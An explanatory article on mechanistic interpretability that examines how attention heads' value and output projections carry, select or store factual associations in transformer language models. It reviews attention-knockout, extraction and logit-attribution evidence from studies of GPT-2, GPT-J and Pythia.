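# How attention heads recall facts through their value and output projections

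## What an attention head reads and writes

A large language model takes a piece of text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", a good model assigns a high probability to "Italy". The model learned this fact by training on large amounts of text, not from a record someone entered. Training adjusted millions or billions of numbers, and some of them make "Italy" more probable than "Spain". Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which numbers do what.

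Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one place in the text to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, transform the information at each place separately. A common view is that the MLP layers store the knowledge. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes heads as mainly routing information and MLP layers as memories that hold knowledge.

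An attention head moves information, but it also multiplies that information by two learned matrices, its value and output projections, and these matrices could store facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that heads often extract the requested fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several kinds of head make contributions that add up to the answer. Whether this counts as recalling knowledge depends on what "recalling" means, and defining it takes a little arithmetic.

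### Tokens and the residual stream

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two models that Geva and colleagues studied, each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix holds a row of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vector for each token in the text and then works only with these vectors, one for each position.

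Every layer then adds something to them. In the usual design the attention heads compute an update for each position and add it in, after which the MLP layer computes another and adds that:

new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them writes the opposite. Its individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would not change the model's behavior. So when researchers say that a vector "contains" the information that something is in Italy, they are referring to a direction in the space, usually a pattern across many coordinates.

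After the last layer, the output matrix multiplies the vector at the final position to give one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Because the vector is a sum and the output matrix is linear, the score for "Italy" is also a sum, with a term from each head and each MLP layer. Layer normalisation complicates this slightly by rescaling the vector before each layer and again before the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that everything in this step except one scaling factor can be merged into the neighbouring matrices, so the score is still a sum, up to a scale that varies from prompt to prompt.

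An MLP layer multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix. It uses no information from other positions. In the Colosseum prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "of", so only attention can bring information about the Colosseum to that position.

### The two halves of a head

Write x_j for the residual stream at position j. The output of one head at position t is

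h(t) = Σ_j A(t,j) · x_j W_V W_O

where the sum runs over all positions j up to and including t. The number A(t,j) is the attention weight from t to j, and the full set of these weights is the attention pattern. Two further matrices produce it, the query projection W_Q and the key projection W_K. The head multiplies x_t by W_Q and each x_j by W_K, takes the dot product of the two results, scales it, and passes the scores for all the positions through softmax, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. A mask sets the weight of every later position to zero.

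The rest of the formula deals with content. W_V maps the source vector to a short value vector, and W_O maps that back to the full width of the stream. No nonlinear step separates them, so they can be combined into one matrix, W_V W_O, called the OV matrix. (Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so they write the product as W_O W_V.) The terms "reads" and "writes" are shorthand for these two multiplications.

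Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves are completely separate. The attention pattern determines how much the head takes from each position, while the OV matrix determines what each position contributes per unit of attention. They imagine running a model that has only attention layers, saving all the attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the input tokens. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes the same division in the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 families, where keys determine which stored pairs the model accesses and values supply the information it retrieves.

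Because of this separation, the OV matrix receives only the source vector and cannot adapt its output to the destination word. One head in the small models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed reads "keep" from earlier in the text and raises the score of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". The same head must then also raise the wrong pairings, "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

In a factual recall prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject comes before the relation. The causal mask stops the subject's position from attending to later tokens, so the subject's vector is the same whatever relation follows. A given head that attends to that position therefore writes in the same direction for every relation. The relation can change only the attention weight, which scales that position's contribution.

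The OV matrix also has low rank. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues use as examples, each layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, and the residual stream has 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions. W_V is then a 768 × 64 matrix and W_O a 64 × 768 matrix. Their product has 589,824 entries but is computed from only 98,304 parameters, and its rank is at most 64 because everything the head reads must pass through a vector of 64 numbers. At least 704 independent directions of the source vector therefore have no effect on what the head writes. Training determines which directions the head keeps and which it discards.

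Studying heads one at a time can miss how they share work. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may show no weight for some job because another head attending to the same token already does it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple parts, chosen so that only a few matter for any given input. In the attention layers, these parts typically span several heads. A fact that no individual head appears to supply could therefore come from several together, although the model is tiny and the attention behaviours traced in the paper are grammatical or positional, not factual.

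### The recall task

Most of the research on this question uses one simple task. The prompt states a fact's subject (the Colosseum) and relation (is in the country of), and the model should continue with the attribute (Italy). Geva and colleagues drew about 1,200 such prompts for each of their two models from the public dataset CounterFact. Chughtai and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand and worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b. This model belongs to a suite, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, that *Pythia* (2023) introduced for this kind of research.

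Chughtai and colleagues also track two sets of wrong answers. If the subject is the Eiffel Tower and the relation is the country it is in, the right answer is "France". The first set, such as "Paris", "iron" and "Gustave", fits only the subject, and the second, such as "Pakistan", "China" and "Sudan", fits only the relation. The wrong answers help distinguish a mechanism that pushes up all countries from one that pushes up everything about the Eiffel Tower, since both would raise "France".

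Both groups keep only prompts that the model gets right. Geva and colleagues require the attribute to be the top prediction, while Chughtai and colleagues accept it anywhere in the top ten. Their results therefore cover successful recall but not what happens when a model gets a fact wrong. The "attribute" is only the first token of the answer, so "Wash" stands in for "Washington".

Finally, the facts come from training, not from the prompt, and models may handle the two differently. Qin and colleagues gave models short contexts such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and then swapped internal vectors between prompts. In these swaps, Beth's vector behaved like a name bound to a role in an abstract family tree. The researchers had also considered whether the model tags the vector with the attribute "has mother Alice", by analogy with earlier evidence on facts from training, but the results were evidence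 against this.

### Reading an internal vector as tokens

To find out what a head has written, or what a subject's vector contains, researchers usually apply the model's output matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, as though it were the final one, and look at which tokens score highest. This is called vocabulary projection, or also the "logit lens" when the vector is the residual stream itself. The results can be easy to interpret. For example, at layer 40 of GPT-2's 48 layers, Geva and colleagues found "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark" among the top tokens for the subject "Iron Man".

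The method assumes that the middle of the network uses the same directions as the end, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports failures in several models. On a sample passage, the projection gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. The projection also systematically favoured certain tokens, with a bias of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

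They identify two causes. The projection leaves out the average amount that later layers add, and the directions in use gradually change from layer to layer. They correct for this by training a small correction for each layer, a linear map plus a constant, that translates the layer's vectors into the form the last layer uses.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge the weakness for early layers. It affects some claims more than others. When the output of a head in an upper layer projects to "Italy", that is decent evidence, since the output matrix will receive the same addition after little further processing. We learn very little when an early vector does not project to "Italy", because the information may lie in a direction that the output matrix ignores but a later head can use.

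### A head in four dimensions

In a toy example, the residual stream has four dimensions and, for simplicity, each coordinate has its own meaning. The output matrix takes the score for "Italy" from the third coordinate and the score for "ancient" from the fourth, and doesn't use the first two.

| Coordinate | Meaning | Subject's vector | What the head adds at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
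| 1 | "located in Italy" | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | "is ancient" | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | output direction for "Italy" | 0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | output direction for "ancient" | 0 | 0 |

The subject's vector at "Colosseum" is (2, 1.5, 0, 0). Vocabulary projection gives it a score of zero for both "Italy" and "ancient", although it encodes both attributes.

We now add a head with one internal dimension, where W_V is the column (1, 0, 0, 0) and W_O is the row (0, 0, 1.5, 0). Multiplying the subject's vector by W_V gives 2 × 1 + 1.5 × 0 = 2, and multiplying that by W_O gives (0, 0, 3, 0). The head attends to the subject with weight 0.6, so it adds (0, 0, 1.8, 0) to the last position. We assume the positions that get the other 0.4 have a zero in their first coordinate and so contribute nothing. The head therefore raises the score for "Italy" by 1.8 and leaves the score for "ancient" unchanged. Softmax exponentiates scores,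 so if the two tokens started with equal scores, "Italy" is now about six times as likely as "ancient".

The OV matrix here is four-by-four, and its only nonzero entry is 1.5, in the first row and third column. The subject's vector also had a 1.5 for "is ancient", but W_V multiplied it by zero.

Suppose the prompt had asked about the building's age instead. The subject's vector would be unchanged, and this head would still write only "Italy". If the new relation cut the head's attention from 0.6 to 0.1, the head would add 0.3 to "Italy" instead of 1.8. To produce "ancient", the model needs another component, such as a second head with W_V = (0, 1, 0, 0) and W_O = (0, 0, 0, 1.5), which at a weight of 0.6 would add 1.35 to "ancient". The choice between attributes thus depends on both the OV matrices, which fix the attributes each head can write, and the attention weights, which set how much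 each head adds for a given prompt.

### Carrying, selecting and storing

"The head recalls that the Colosseum is in Italy" can mean three different things, and the literature doesn't always keep them apart.

A head *carries* a fact when the attribute is already prominent in the vector it reads and the head only moves it to the position where the model uses it. Suppose earlier layers had recalled the fact by writing (0, 0, 3, 0) at the subject, making "Italy" the top token there. A head with W_V = (0, 0, 1, 0), W_O = (0, 0, 1, 0) and an attention weight of 0.6 would copy the attribute across and add 1.8 to "Italy".

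A head *selects* a fact when it picks out one of the many attributes the vector holds. In the worked example, the information that the Colosseum is in Italy comes from earlier layers, and the head translates it into the output direction while dropping the other attributes. Geva and colleagues found that early MLP layers load the subject's last token with many attributes before the upper heads read it, which is a reason to take this case seriously.

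A head *stores* a fact when the link between subject and attribute is in the head's own weights. The worked example becomes such a case if its numbers stay the same but the first coordinate means "this token is Colosseum" and the second means something equally uninformative, such as "this token ends a name". The subject's vector is still (2, 1.5, 0, 0), and the head still computes 2, then 3, then 1.8 for "Italy", but nothing before the head now contains information about Italy. The entry of 1.5 in the first row and third column is the only place in the model that links the Colosseum to Italy. The head is now a very small associative memory, a matrix that returns one member of a pair when given the other.

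So an OV matrix that selects and one that stores can have exactly the same entries. Which of the two a matrix does depends only on what the input direction represents. We can't tell from the head's weights alone, because we also need to know what the earlier layers write to that direction.

The difference still matters in practice. If the head selects the fact, it also works for the Pantheon and Vesuvius, because their vectors also contain "located in Italy", whereas a head that stores the fact works only for the Colosseum. Removing a head that selects leaves the fact at the subject's position, where another head might read it, but if the head stored the fact, the model loses it. Editing W_O so that the head writes "Spain" changes the location the model gives for everything in Italy if the head selects, and only for the Colosseum if it stores.

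Carrying is a little easier to recognise from the weights. A matrix that copies maps some direction back onto itself, so it has a positive eigenvalue. The toy carrying head has an eigenvalue of 1, while the toy head that selects or stores has only zero eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues in this way and judged that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were doing a significant amount of copying, though they warn that the measure is not proof. The right description still depends on the input as well. If the subject's vector had been (2, 0, 0, 0), the selecting head would have had no second attribute to leave out, and "carrying with a change of direction" would describe it better.

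The same problem affects a number that Geva and colleagues use to argue against pure carrying. They took the cases in which an attention layer's update had the right answer as its top token, and looked up where that answer ranked in the projection of the subject's vector. The average rank was 999.5. They conclude that attention doesn't simply pass on an attribute that already ranked first. That seems right, but rank 1,000 out of 50,000 is within the top 2 per cent, and a minority of very poor ranks could raise the average a lot. A poor rank may also mean that the attribute sits in a direction the output matrix doesn't read, as "located in Italy" does in the toy example. The finding is evidence against copying "Italy" unchanged, but it doesn't measure how much competition the attribute faced inside the vector.

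Clear cases of heads storing facts exist in very small models. In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, a head reads only token embeddings (and, in some designs, position signals). Elhage and colleagues found a head in such a model that, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", raises the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. No earlier layer could have retrieved that association. For larger models, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) builds on the same idea by multiplying the embedding matrix, a head's OV matrix and the output matrix together. The product shows what the head would write if it read bare tokens, although upper heads in a deep model never do.

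A single token does not always identify a subject. GPT-2 and GPT-J split the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", none of which identifies him on its own. The model has to combine these tokens before any head can respond to Mennea, and the components that combine them could also add facts about him.

Embeddings also contain some information about the subject. Geva and colleagues projected the embeddings of subject tokens onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in a set of distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the best token of each subject, an average of 19.3 per cent of the top 50 appeared in the set in GPT-2, and 28.6 per cent in GPT-J. Some of what a head seems to store may therefore already be present in the embedding.

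A head can also store only part of a fact. For example, when a model recalls that the Colosseum is in Italy, the head might read a direction that means "in Rome" and turn it into "Italy". The head then stores the link from Rome to Italy, and some earlier layer stores the link from the Colosseum to Rome.

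## Evidence from blocking attention

A head's weights alone can't show whether the head selects a fact or stores it. Researchers can also interfere with a model while it answers a question and see what it loses. In 2023 Geva and colleagues did this with GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). GPT-2 answered 1,209 queries correctly, and GPT-J answered 1,199.

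### Attention knockout

Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model should predict "Apple" at the last token, "by". Attention knockout blocks some of the attention through which information about Beats Music reaches that position. The researchers set the last position's attention scores for chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those attention weights zero. They did this in every head of nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measured how much the probability of the original answer changed. They moved this window of layers up through the network to find the depth at which each connection mattered.

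Blocking attention to the subject's tokens lowered the answer's probability most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60 per cent in relative terms (from 0.5 to 0.2, for example). Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the effect coming from earlier layers. Geva and colleagues treat every token outside the subject as expressing the relation, so they conclude that the relation reaches the last position before the subject does.

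Nearly all of the subject's contribution comes from its last token. When the researchers left attention open to only an earlier subject token, the answer typically lost 50 to 100 per cent of its probability, but when they left it open to only the last one, the prediction usually stayed the same. This is because the causal mask lets only the last token of a name attend to all the others.

They also estimated how much each internal vector contributes to the answer's score without blocking attention, by multiplying the vector by the gradient of that score. By this estimate, the subject's tokens stay relevant for about two thirds of the network's depth, while the relation's tokens matter only in the first few layers.

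So attention moves information the model needs from the subject's position to the last position, but these results don't show what that information is. It could be the answer "Apple" (carrying), a mixture of facts about Beats Music from which a head picks one (selecting), or just the identity of Beats Music, which a head itself turns into "Apple" (storing).

### How the subject's vector fills with attributes

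To find out what the heads can read, Geva and colleagues applied the count they had made for the embeddings to the vectors in every layer. They call the result the attributes rate, which is the share of a vector's top 50 tokens that appear in the subject's list of Wikipedia words. For GPT-2, these lists held about 1,150 tokens per subject, so 50 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would score about 2 per cent.

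The rate climbs through the layers to nearly 50 per cent at the subject's last token. In the middle and upper layers, it is much higher there than at the subject's first token, the token after the subject or the end of the prompt. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2's top tokens at layer 25 include generic ones such as "Jr", "Sr" and "era", but by layer 35 they include "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

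To see where these words come from, the researchers then set either the MLP or the attention updates to the subject's last token to zero in ten consecutive layers, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Cancelling early MLP updates reduced the rate by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30 per cent. GPT-J showed a similar pattern. These results are evidence for subject enrichment, in which early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token.

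A token counts as an "attribute" if it occurs in the paragraphs about the subject, whether or not it expresses a fact about the subject. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A rate of 50 per cent therefore shows that the vector encodes many related words, but not that it encodes the particular fact the prompt asks for. The measure also depends on vocabulary projection, which is unreliable in early layers. Geva and colleagues reply that the rate is still rising in the last few layers, where the projection is more reliable.

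Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the cancelling experiment with a looser match, counting a token if its meaning was close enough to a word in the subject's list, as measured by a separate model. The early MLP layers again mattered most in the same 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, tested with 100 facts and windows of five layers. In Qwen models, the early attention layers mattered most.

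Models that take images as input also provide some indirect support. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) examined LLaVA models, which developers build by training an ordinary language model to accept images. The underlying language models used early MLP layers at the subject's tokens to recall facts. The LLaVA models had lost this early stage, and only the later stage at the end of the prompt was still active.

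Cancelling ten layers in a row can't show what each one contributes. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject's vector before the model can answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only a few chosen layers process Merkel's vector. In the layers between, they substituted vectors from the same prompt with Bill Gates as the subject. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's vector.

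For most of the facts tested in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a Qwen model of the same size, the necessary layers were few and not adjacent. A different set of layers, extending deeper into the network, was usually also sufficient. The 88 per cent fall in GPT-2 is therefore good evidence that a band of early MLP layers normally does the enriching, but it does not show that every layer in the band contributes to a given fact, or that the model has no other way to recall it.

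### Extraction events

Next, Geva and colleagues took each layer's attention update at the last position, summed over heads, and projected it onto the vocabulary. If the top token matched the model's final answer, they called this an extraction event. The extraction rate is the share of queries with such an event in at least one layer.

In GPT-2, the rate was 68.2 per cent for attention layers and 31.3 per cent for MLP layers. In GPT-J, the rates were 76.7 and 41 per cent. The events in attention layers happened mostly in the upper layers, at the same depth where blocking attention to the subject did the most damage. A natural explanation for the damage, then, is that the answer reaches the last position through its connection to the subject.

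The MLP layers did not just repeat what the attention layers had already extracted. An attention event came before the MLP event in 17.4 per cent of cases, and in another 10.2 per cent the attention layers had no event. Both figures appear to be shares of all queries. If so, roughly a fifth of GPT-2's correct answers had no extraction event anywhere, and the model must have built them from updates that each favoured some other token.

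Combining the two methods shows which positions the attention layers depend on. The table gives the attention layers' extraction rate when the last position cannot attend to certain tokens.

| Tokens blocked | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Everything outside the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All but the subject's last token and the prompt's last token | 44.4% | 34.8% |
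| All but the prompt's last token | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| All but the prompt's first token | 0% | 0% |

Geva and colleagues point out that in GPT-2 the rate partly recovers, to 44.4 per cent, when the last position can read only itself and the subject's last token. They infer that the critical information is at these two positions. GPT-J fits this less well, because its rate under the same restriction is only 34.8 per cent, lower than when the last position can read only the whole subject.

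In the row where the last position can read only itself, attention layers still produced the answer for about a third of GPT-2's queries, although their heads were not reading the subject. Either the answer had already arrived through layers outside the blocked window, or the last position's vector held something that the heads could turn into the answer. An extraction event shows that an attention layer wrote the answer, but in some of these events a head may be repeating an answer that an earlier layer had retrieved.

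### What the heads need from the subject

The answer's average rank in the subject's vector is 999.5, while up to about half of that vector's top 50 tokens are words related to the subject (the attributes rate). If the heads merely carried the vector across, many of these words would rank above the answer in the update. Instead the answer ranks first, so something between the subject's position and the update has promoted it over the other words, as we would expect if the heads were selecting it.

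However, the change in rank doesn't show whether a head selects the answer or stores it. If the subject's vector contained nothing about the answer and a head supplied it from its own weights, the answer would still rank poorly before the head and first after it. The update also sums the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so the promotion may not come from any single head.

In another experiment, Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early point in the network (the embeddings, or layer 1, 5, 10 or 20) instead of the current ones. The heads therefore received a subject representation that the model had not finished enriching, and the extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent. Replacing the vectors of tokens outside the subject in the same way had a weaker effect, which suggests that those vectors are ready much earlier.

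This is evidence against the idea that heads recognise a bare name and supply the fact entirely from their own weights. If they did, an early vector should have worked nearly as well. But the early layers also combine the pieces of names like Pietro Mennea's, so an early vector may fail only because it doesn't yet identify the subject. The first layer seems to do a lot of this general kind of preparation, since even for tokens outside the subject, moving from embeddings to layer 1 raised the extraction rate from 5 to 59 per cent. A cleaner test would need a vector that fully identifies the subject but contains none of its attributes, and it isn't obvious how to make one.

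The experiment also leaves much of the extraction intact. Some facts may already be in early vectors, and others may be in the heads. Geva and colleagues argue that the heads hold the facts in some of their cases, because they found subject-attribute pairs in certain heads' weights.

### The three-step account

Geva and colleagues combined these findings into a three-step account. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token, the relation moves to the last position, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector. Chughtai and colleagues describe the account in the same terms. This order makes sense because a head at the last position can use the relation to set its attention weights only after the relation has arrived there.

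Geva and colleagues tried blocking windows of 1 to 21 layers and found the same two stages with nearly all of them, but wider windows caused larger drops. In GPT-2, blocking the relation's tokens in a single layer had no noticeable effect, perhaps because the relation arrives gradually over several layers. The figure of 60 per cent therefore reflects the effect of blocking nine layers together, and doesn't measure the importance of any one layer, let alone any one head.

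Information can also leak around a block. The last position may have already received information about the subject in a layer below the window. Blocking several layers at once reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When the relation follows the subject, as in "Beats Music is owned by", the relation's tokens can also attend to the subject, and the last position can then attend to them. Hochman and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that enrichment and extraction can take place at the relation's positions. Leakage tends to make the measured drops too small, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the subject connection matters. But it makes the labels less certain, because blocking the "relation" tokens may also block some information about the subject.

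The first token of the prompt creates the opposite problem, because blocking attention to it usually lowers the answer's probability a lot, whatever the token is. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first position always left open, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other tokens in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20 per cent to less than 5. The two stages still occurred in the same order.

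The softmax is a likely explanation. Attention weights must sum to one, so blocking one position spreads its weight over the others. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token, 0.15 to the subject and 0.05 to the rest. Blocking the first token raises the subject's weight to 0.75, so the head writes five times as much from the subject as before. The table of extraction rates fits this explanation. The attention layers never produced the answer when the last position could read only the first token, so the first token seems to affect recall without supplying the fact.

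Extraction events also have a weakness, because the criterion depends only on the top token. It excludes updates that rank the answer second and includes updates that repeat an answer already present. The projection might also miss an answer that had already reached the last position in some other form.

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested this last possibility in three multilingual models. They took the vector at the last position of one prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed another, such as "The language spoken in Germany is". Vectors from certain middle layers made the model answer "Berlin", which combines the inserted vector's relation with the new prompt's subject. Vectors from later layers made it answer "Paris". In English, the switch came at the layers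 where extraction events peaked. If "Paris" had been present earlier in a hidden form, vectors from earlier layers would already have produced it. This result is the best support for using extraction events to date the answer's arrival, and it also shows that the last position holds the relation before it holds the answer.

The same researchers repeated the knockout and extraction measurements, and the results required changes to the account. In all three models the subject mattered most in the later layers, as in GPT-2, but the effect of the tokens outside the subject was no longer confined to earlier layers. In XGLM, a model with 7.5 billion parameters, blocking these tokens hurt most in the early layers but continued to hurt until the end. In EuroLLM, with 9 billion parameters, and in mT5, which processes its input in a separate encoder, the effect of blocking them peaked once in the early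 layers and again in the late ones.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) counted only some of the tokens outside the subject as the relation, and found that the subject and the relation both reached the last position in layers 10 to 20. The clear separation that Geva and colleagues saw may be partly due to the two models they chose and to what they counted as the relation.

Extraction also changed, with the MLP layers playing a prominent part in XGLM and EuroLLM. Fierro and colleagues checked whether these layers were passing on an answer that attention had already extracted, and for most languages they were not. In English, attention still dominated, as it did in GPT-2. Extraction rates varied a lot between languages, which the researchers think may be partly because the top-token rule is strict.

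### Correct answers without recall

All these measurements in GPT-2 and GPT-J treat a correct answer as a recalled fact, but the model may have guessed. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 GPT-2 queries and found 510 in which the model could have relied on a shortcut. In 335 of them, the wording of the prompt suggested the answer. In 155 a person's name did, as when the model assigns Italian citizenship to Giuseppe Angeli, and in 20 both did. They also found 365 queries about subjects so obscure that the model had probably never memorised the fact. They estimate that only about 478 queries are likely to involve exact recall. Eight queries also contain the word "not", which makes the recorded answer false, as in one that says Louis Bonaparte's language is not the language of the "French".

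They then built separate sets of prompts for different kinds of prediction. For exact recall, they required a well-known subject, a correct answer that appeared among the top three predictions for at least five paraphrases, and no sign of a shortcut. For shortcuts, they invented names so the model would have no facts to recall. For guesses, they used answers that appeared for only one paraphrase. They also included a set of ordinary Wikipedia sentences for comparison. The table shows how much the prediction's probability dropped when they blocked attention in GPT-2.

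| Kind of prediction | Blocking the subject | Blocking the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Shortcuts | little or none | 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

The entry "15% to 45%" is quoted from the paper. It probably means 15 per cent, compared with the 45 per cent that Geva and colleagues reported, because Saynova and colleagues cite it as evidence that the other tokens matter less in exact recall. They conclude that the original results averaged over exact recall and guesswork. Exact recall relies more on the subject than those results suggested, and less on early information from the rest of the prompt.

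The extraction rates were also higher for exact recall than in the original sample, and much lower for guesses. With shortcuts, the answer seemed to come from MLP layers at the last position. A separate test supported enrichment. The researchers added noise to the subject's embeddings, then restored the undamaged output of a few components at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. MLP layers in the middle of the network stood out clearly at the subject's last token for exact recall, but not for any of the other kinds.

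The new set for exact recall in GPT-2 contains 1,322 prompts but only 191 different facts, all about popular subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that their filters miss some shortcuts. Nearly all the prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject usually blocks the first token too, which could explain part of the 80 per cent drop. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the ordinary sentences also begin with their subject, and the same block caused only a 7 per cent drop there.

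## Evidence from splitting the answer's score among heads

An extraction event shows that an attention layer wrote the answer, but not which of the layer's 32 heads in Pythia-2.8b were responsible. Chughtai and colleagues split the answer's score into the amount each head adds, then split each head's amount by the tokens the head attended to. They used 106 prompts covering ten relations, all in the form "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They included "Fact:" because the model did slightly better with it.

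### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) reads off one component's term in the sum that makes up a token's score, or logit. Write t for the last position, u_a for the column of the output matrix that belongs to token a, and σ for the number by which the final normalisation divides the vector. Then

score(a) = (1/σ) · Σ_c c(t) · u_a

where c(t) is what component c adds at position t. The DLA of a single head h is its own term in this sum:

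DLA(h, a) = h(t) · u_a / σ

The terms don't separate perfectly, because σ depends on the whole vector and therefore on every component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) fixes σ at its value from the model's run on the prompt. The score is then linear in each component's output, and the terms add up exactly. Researchers also usually subtract the average score over the vocabulary, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities. A head with a DLA of 1 for "Italy" therefore raises the score of "Italy" by 1 relative to the average token.

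Direct logit attribution (DLA) counts only what a component adds to the answer's score at the last position, not its effect on later components. The early MLP layers that enrich the subject's vector write at the subject's position, so their DLA for the answer is zero, no matter how much the answer depends on them. DLA can therefore show which components add directly to the answer's score, but not where the model stored the fact.

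A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues could take the split one step further. The part of a head's DLA that comes from position j is

DLA(h, j, a) = A(t,j) · (x_j W_V W_O) · u_a / σ

where x_j is the vector at position j, after the normalisation that comes before the head. Adding this up over the subject's tokens gives the head's subject part, and adding it up over the relation's tokens gives its relation part. In the four-dimensional example, the head's contribution of 1.8 to "Italy" came entirely from the subject.

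The split shows which position the head read from but not how the information got there. Attention in earlier layers may have moved it from another position. Chughtai and colleagues think the labels are mostly sensible for prompts as short as theirs, but may be misleading for longer ones.

### Subject heads

For each relation, Chughtai and colleagues averaged each head's subject part and relation part for the right answer over all prompts with that relation. A head is a subject head if its average subject part is more than ten times its average relation part, and a relation head if its average relation part is more than ten times its average subject part. All other heads are mixed heads.

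A subject head attends from the last position to the subject and writes attributes of a certain category, regardless of the relation in the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still adds a significant amount to the score of "basketball". The researchers call this "misfiring". The relation comes after Jordan's name, so it cannot change what the head reads at the name's position.

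Some subject heads have narrow categories. L22H17 (head 17 of layer 22, counting from zero) writes "basketball" but no other sport. It attends strongly to basketball players whatever the relation, and less strongly to other athletes. L17H2 is broader and writes countries, cities and currencies. Other heads have categories that are hard to name. Across 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, the tokens that L21H9 raised most included "beer", "tennis", "guns" and "coffee". The researchers labeled it "hedonism, wealth, sport, violence".

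A subject head reads a vector that holds many categories of attribute and writes one of them, so it does seem to select. But its choice doesn't depend on which fact the prompt requests. L22H17 would write the same category for Michael Jordan if the prompt were about his country, league or language.

### Relation heads and MLP layers

Relation heads attend to the relation's tokens and raise the scores of many attributes that fit the relation, largely regardless of the subject. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the most important relation head ranks "games", "roles", "role" and "genres" highest, with "soccer" sixth, "tennis" ninth and "basketball" thirty-first. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the equivalent head ranks "territory" and "territories" highest, with "England" fifth and "France" eleventh.

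To check that these heads ignore the subject, the researchers took pairs of prompts with the same relation but different subjects, and replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads in one prompt with those from the other. Performance did not drop on average for sports, but one of the two measures fell slightly for countries.

A relation head therefore doesn't recall anything about Michael Jordan or link any subject to an attribute. Its weights may link "sport" to the names of sports, or the vector at the relation's tokens may already contain those names for the head to read.

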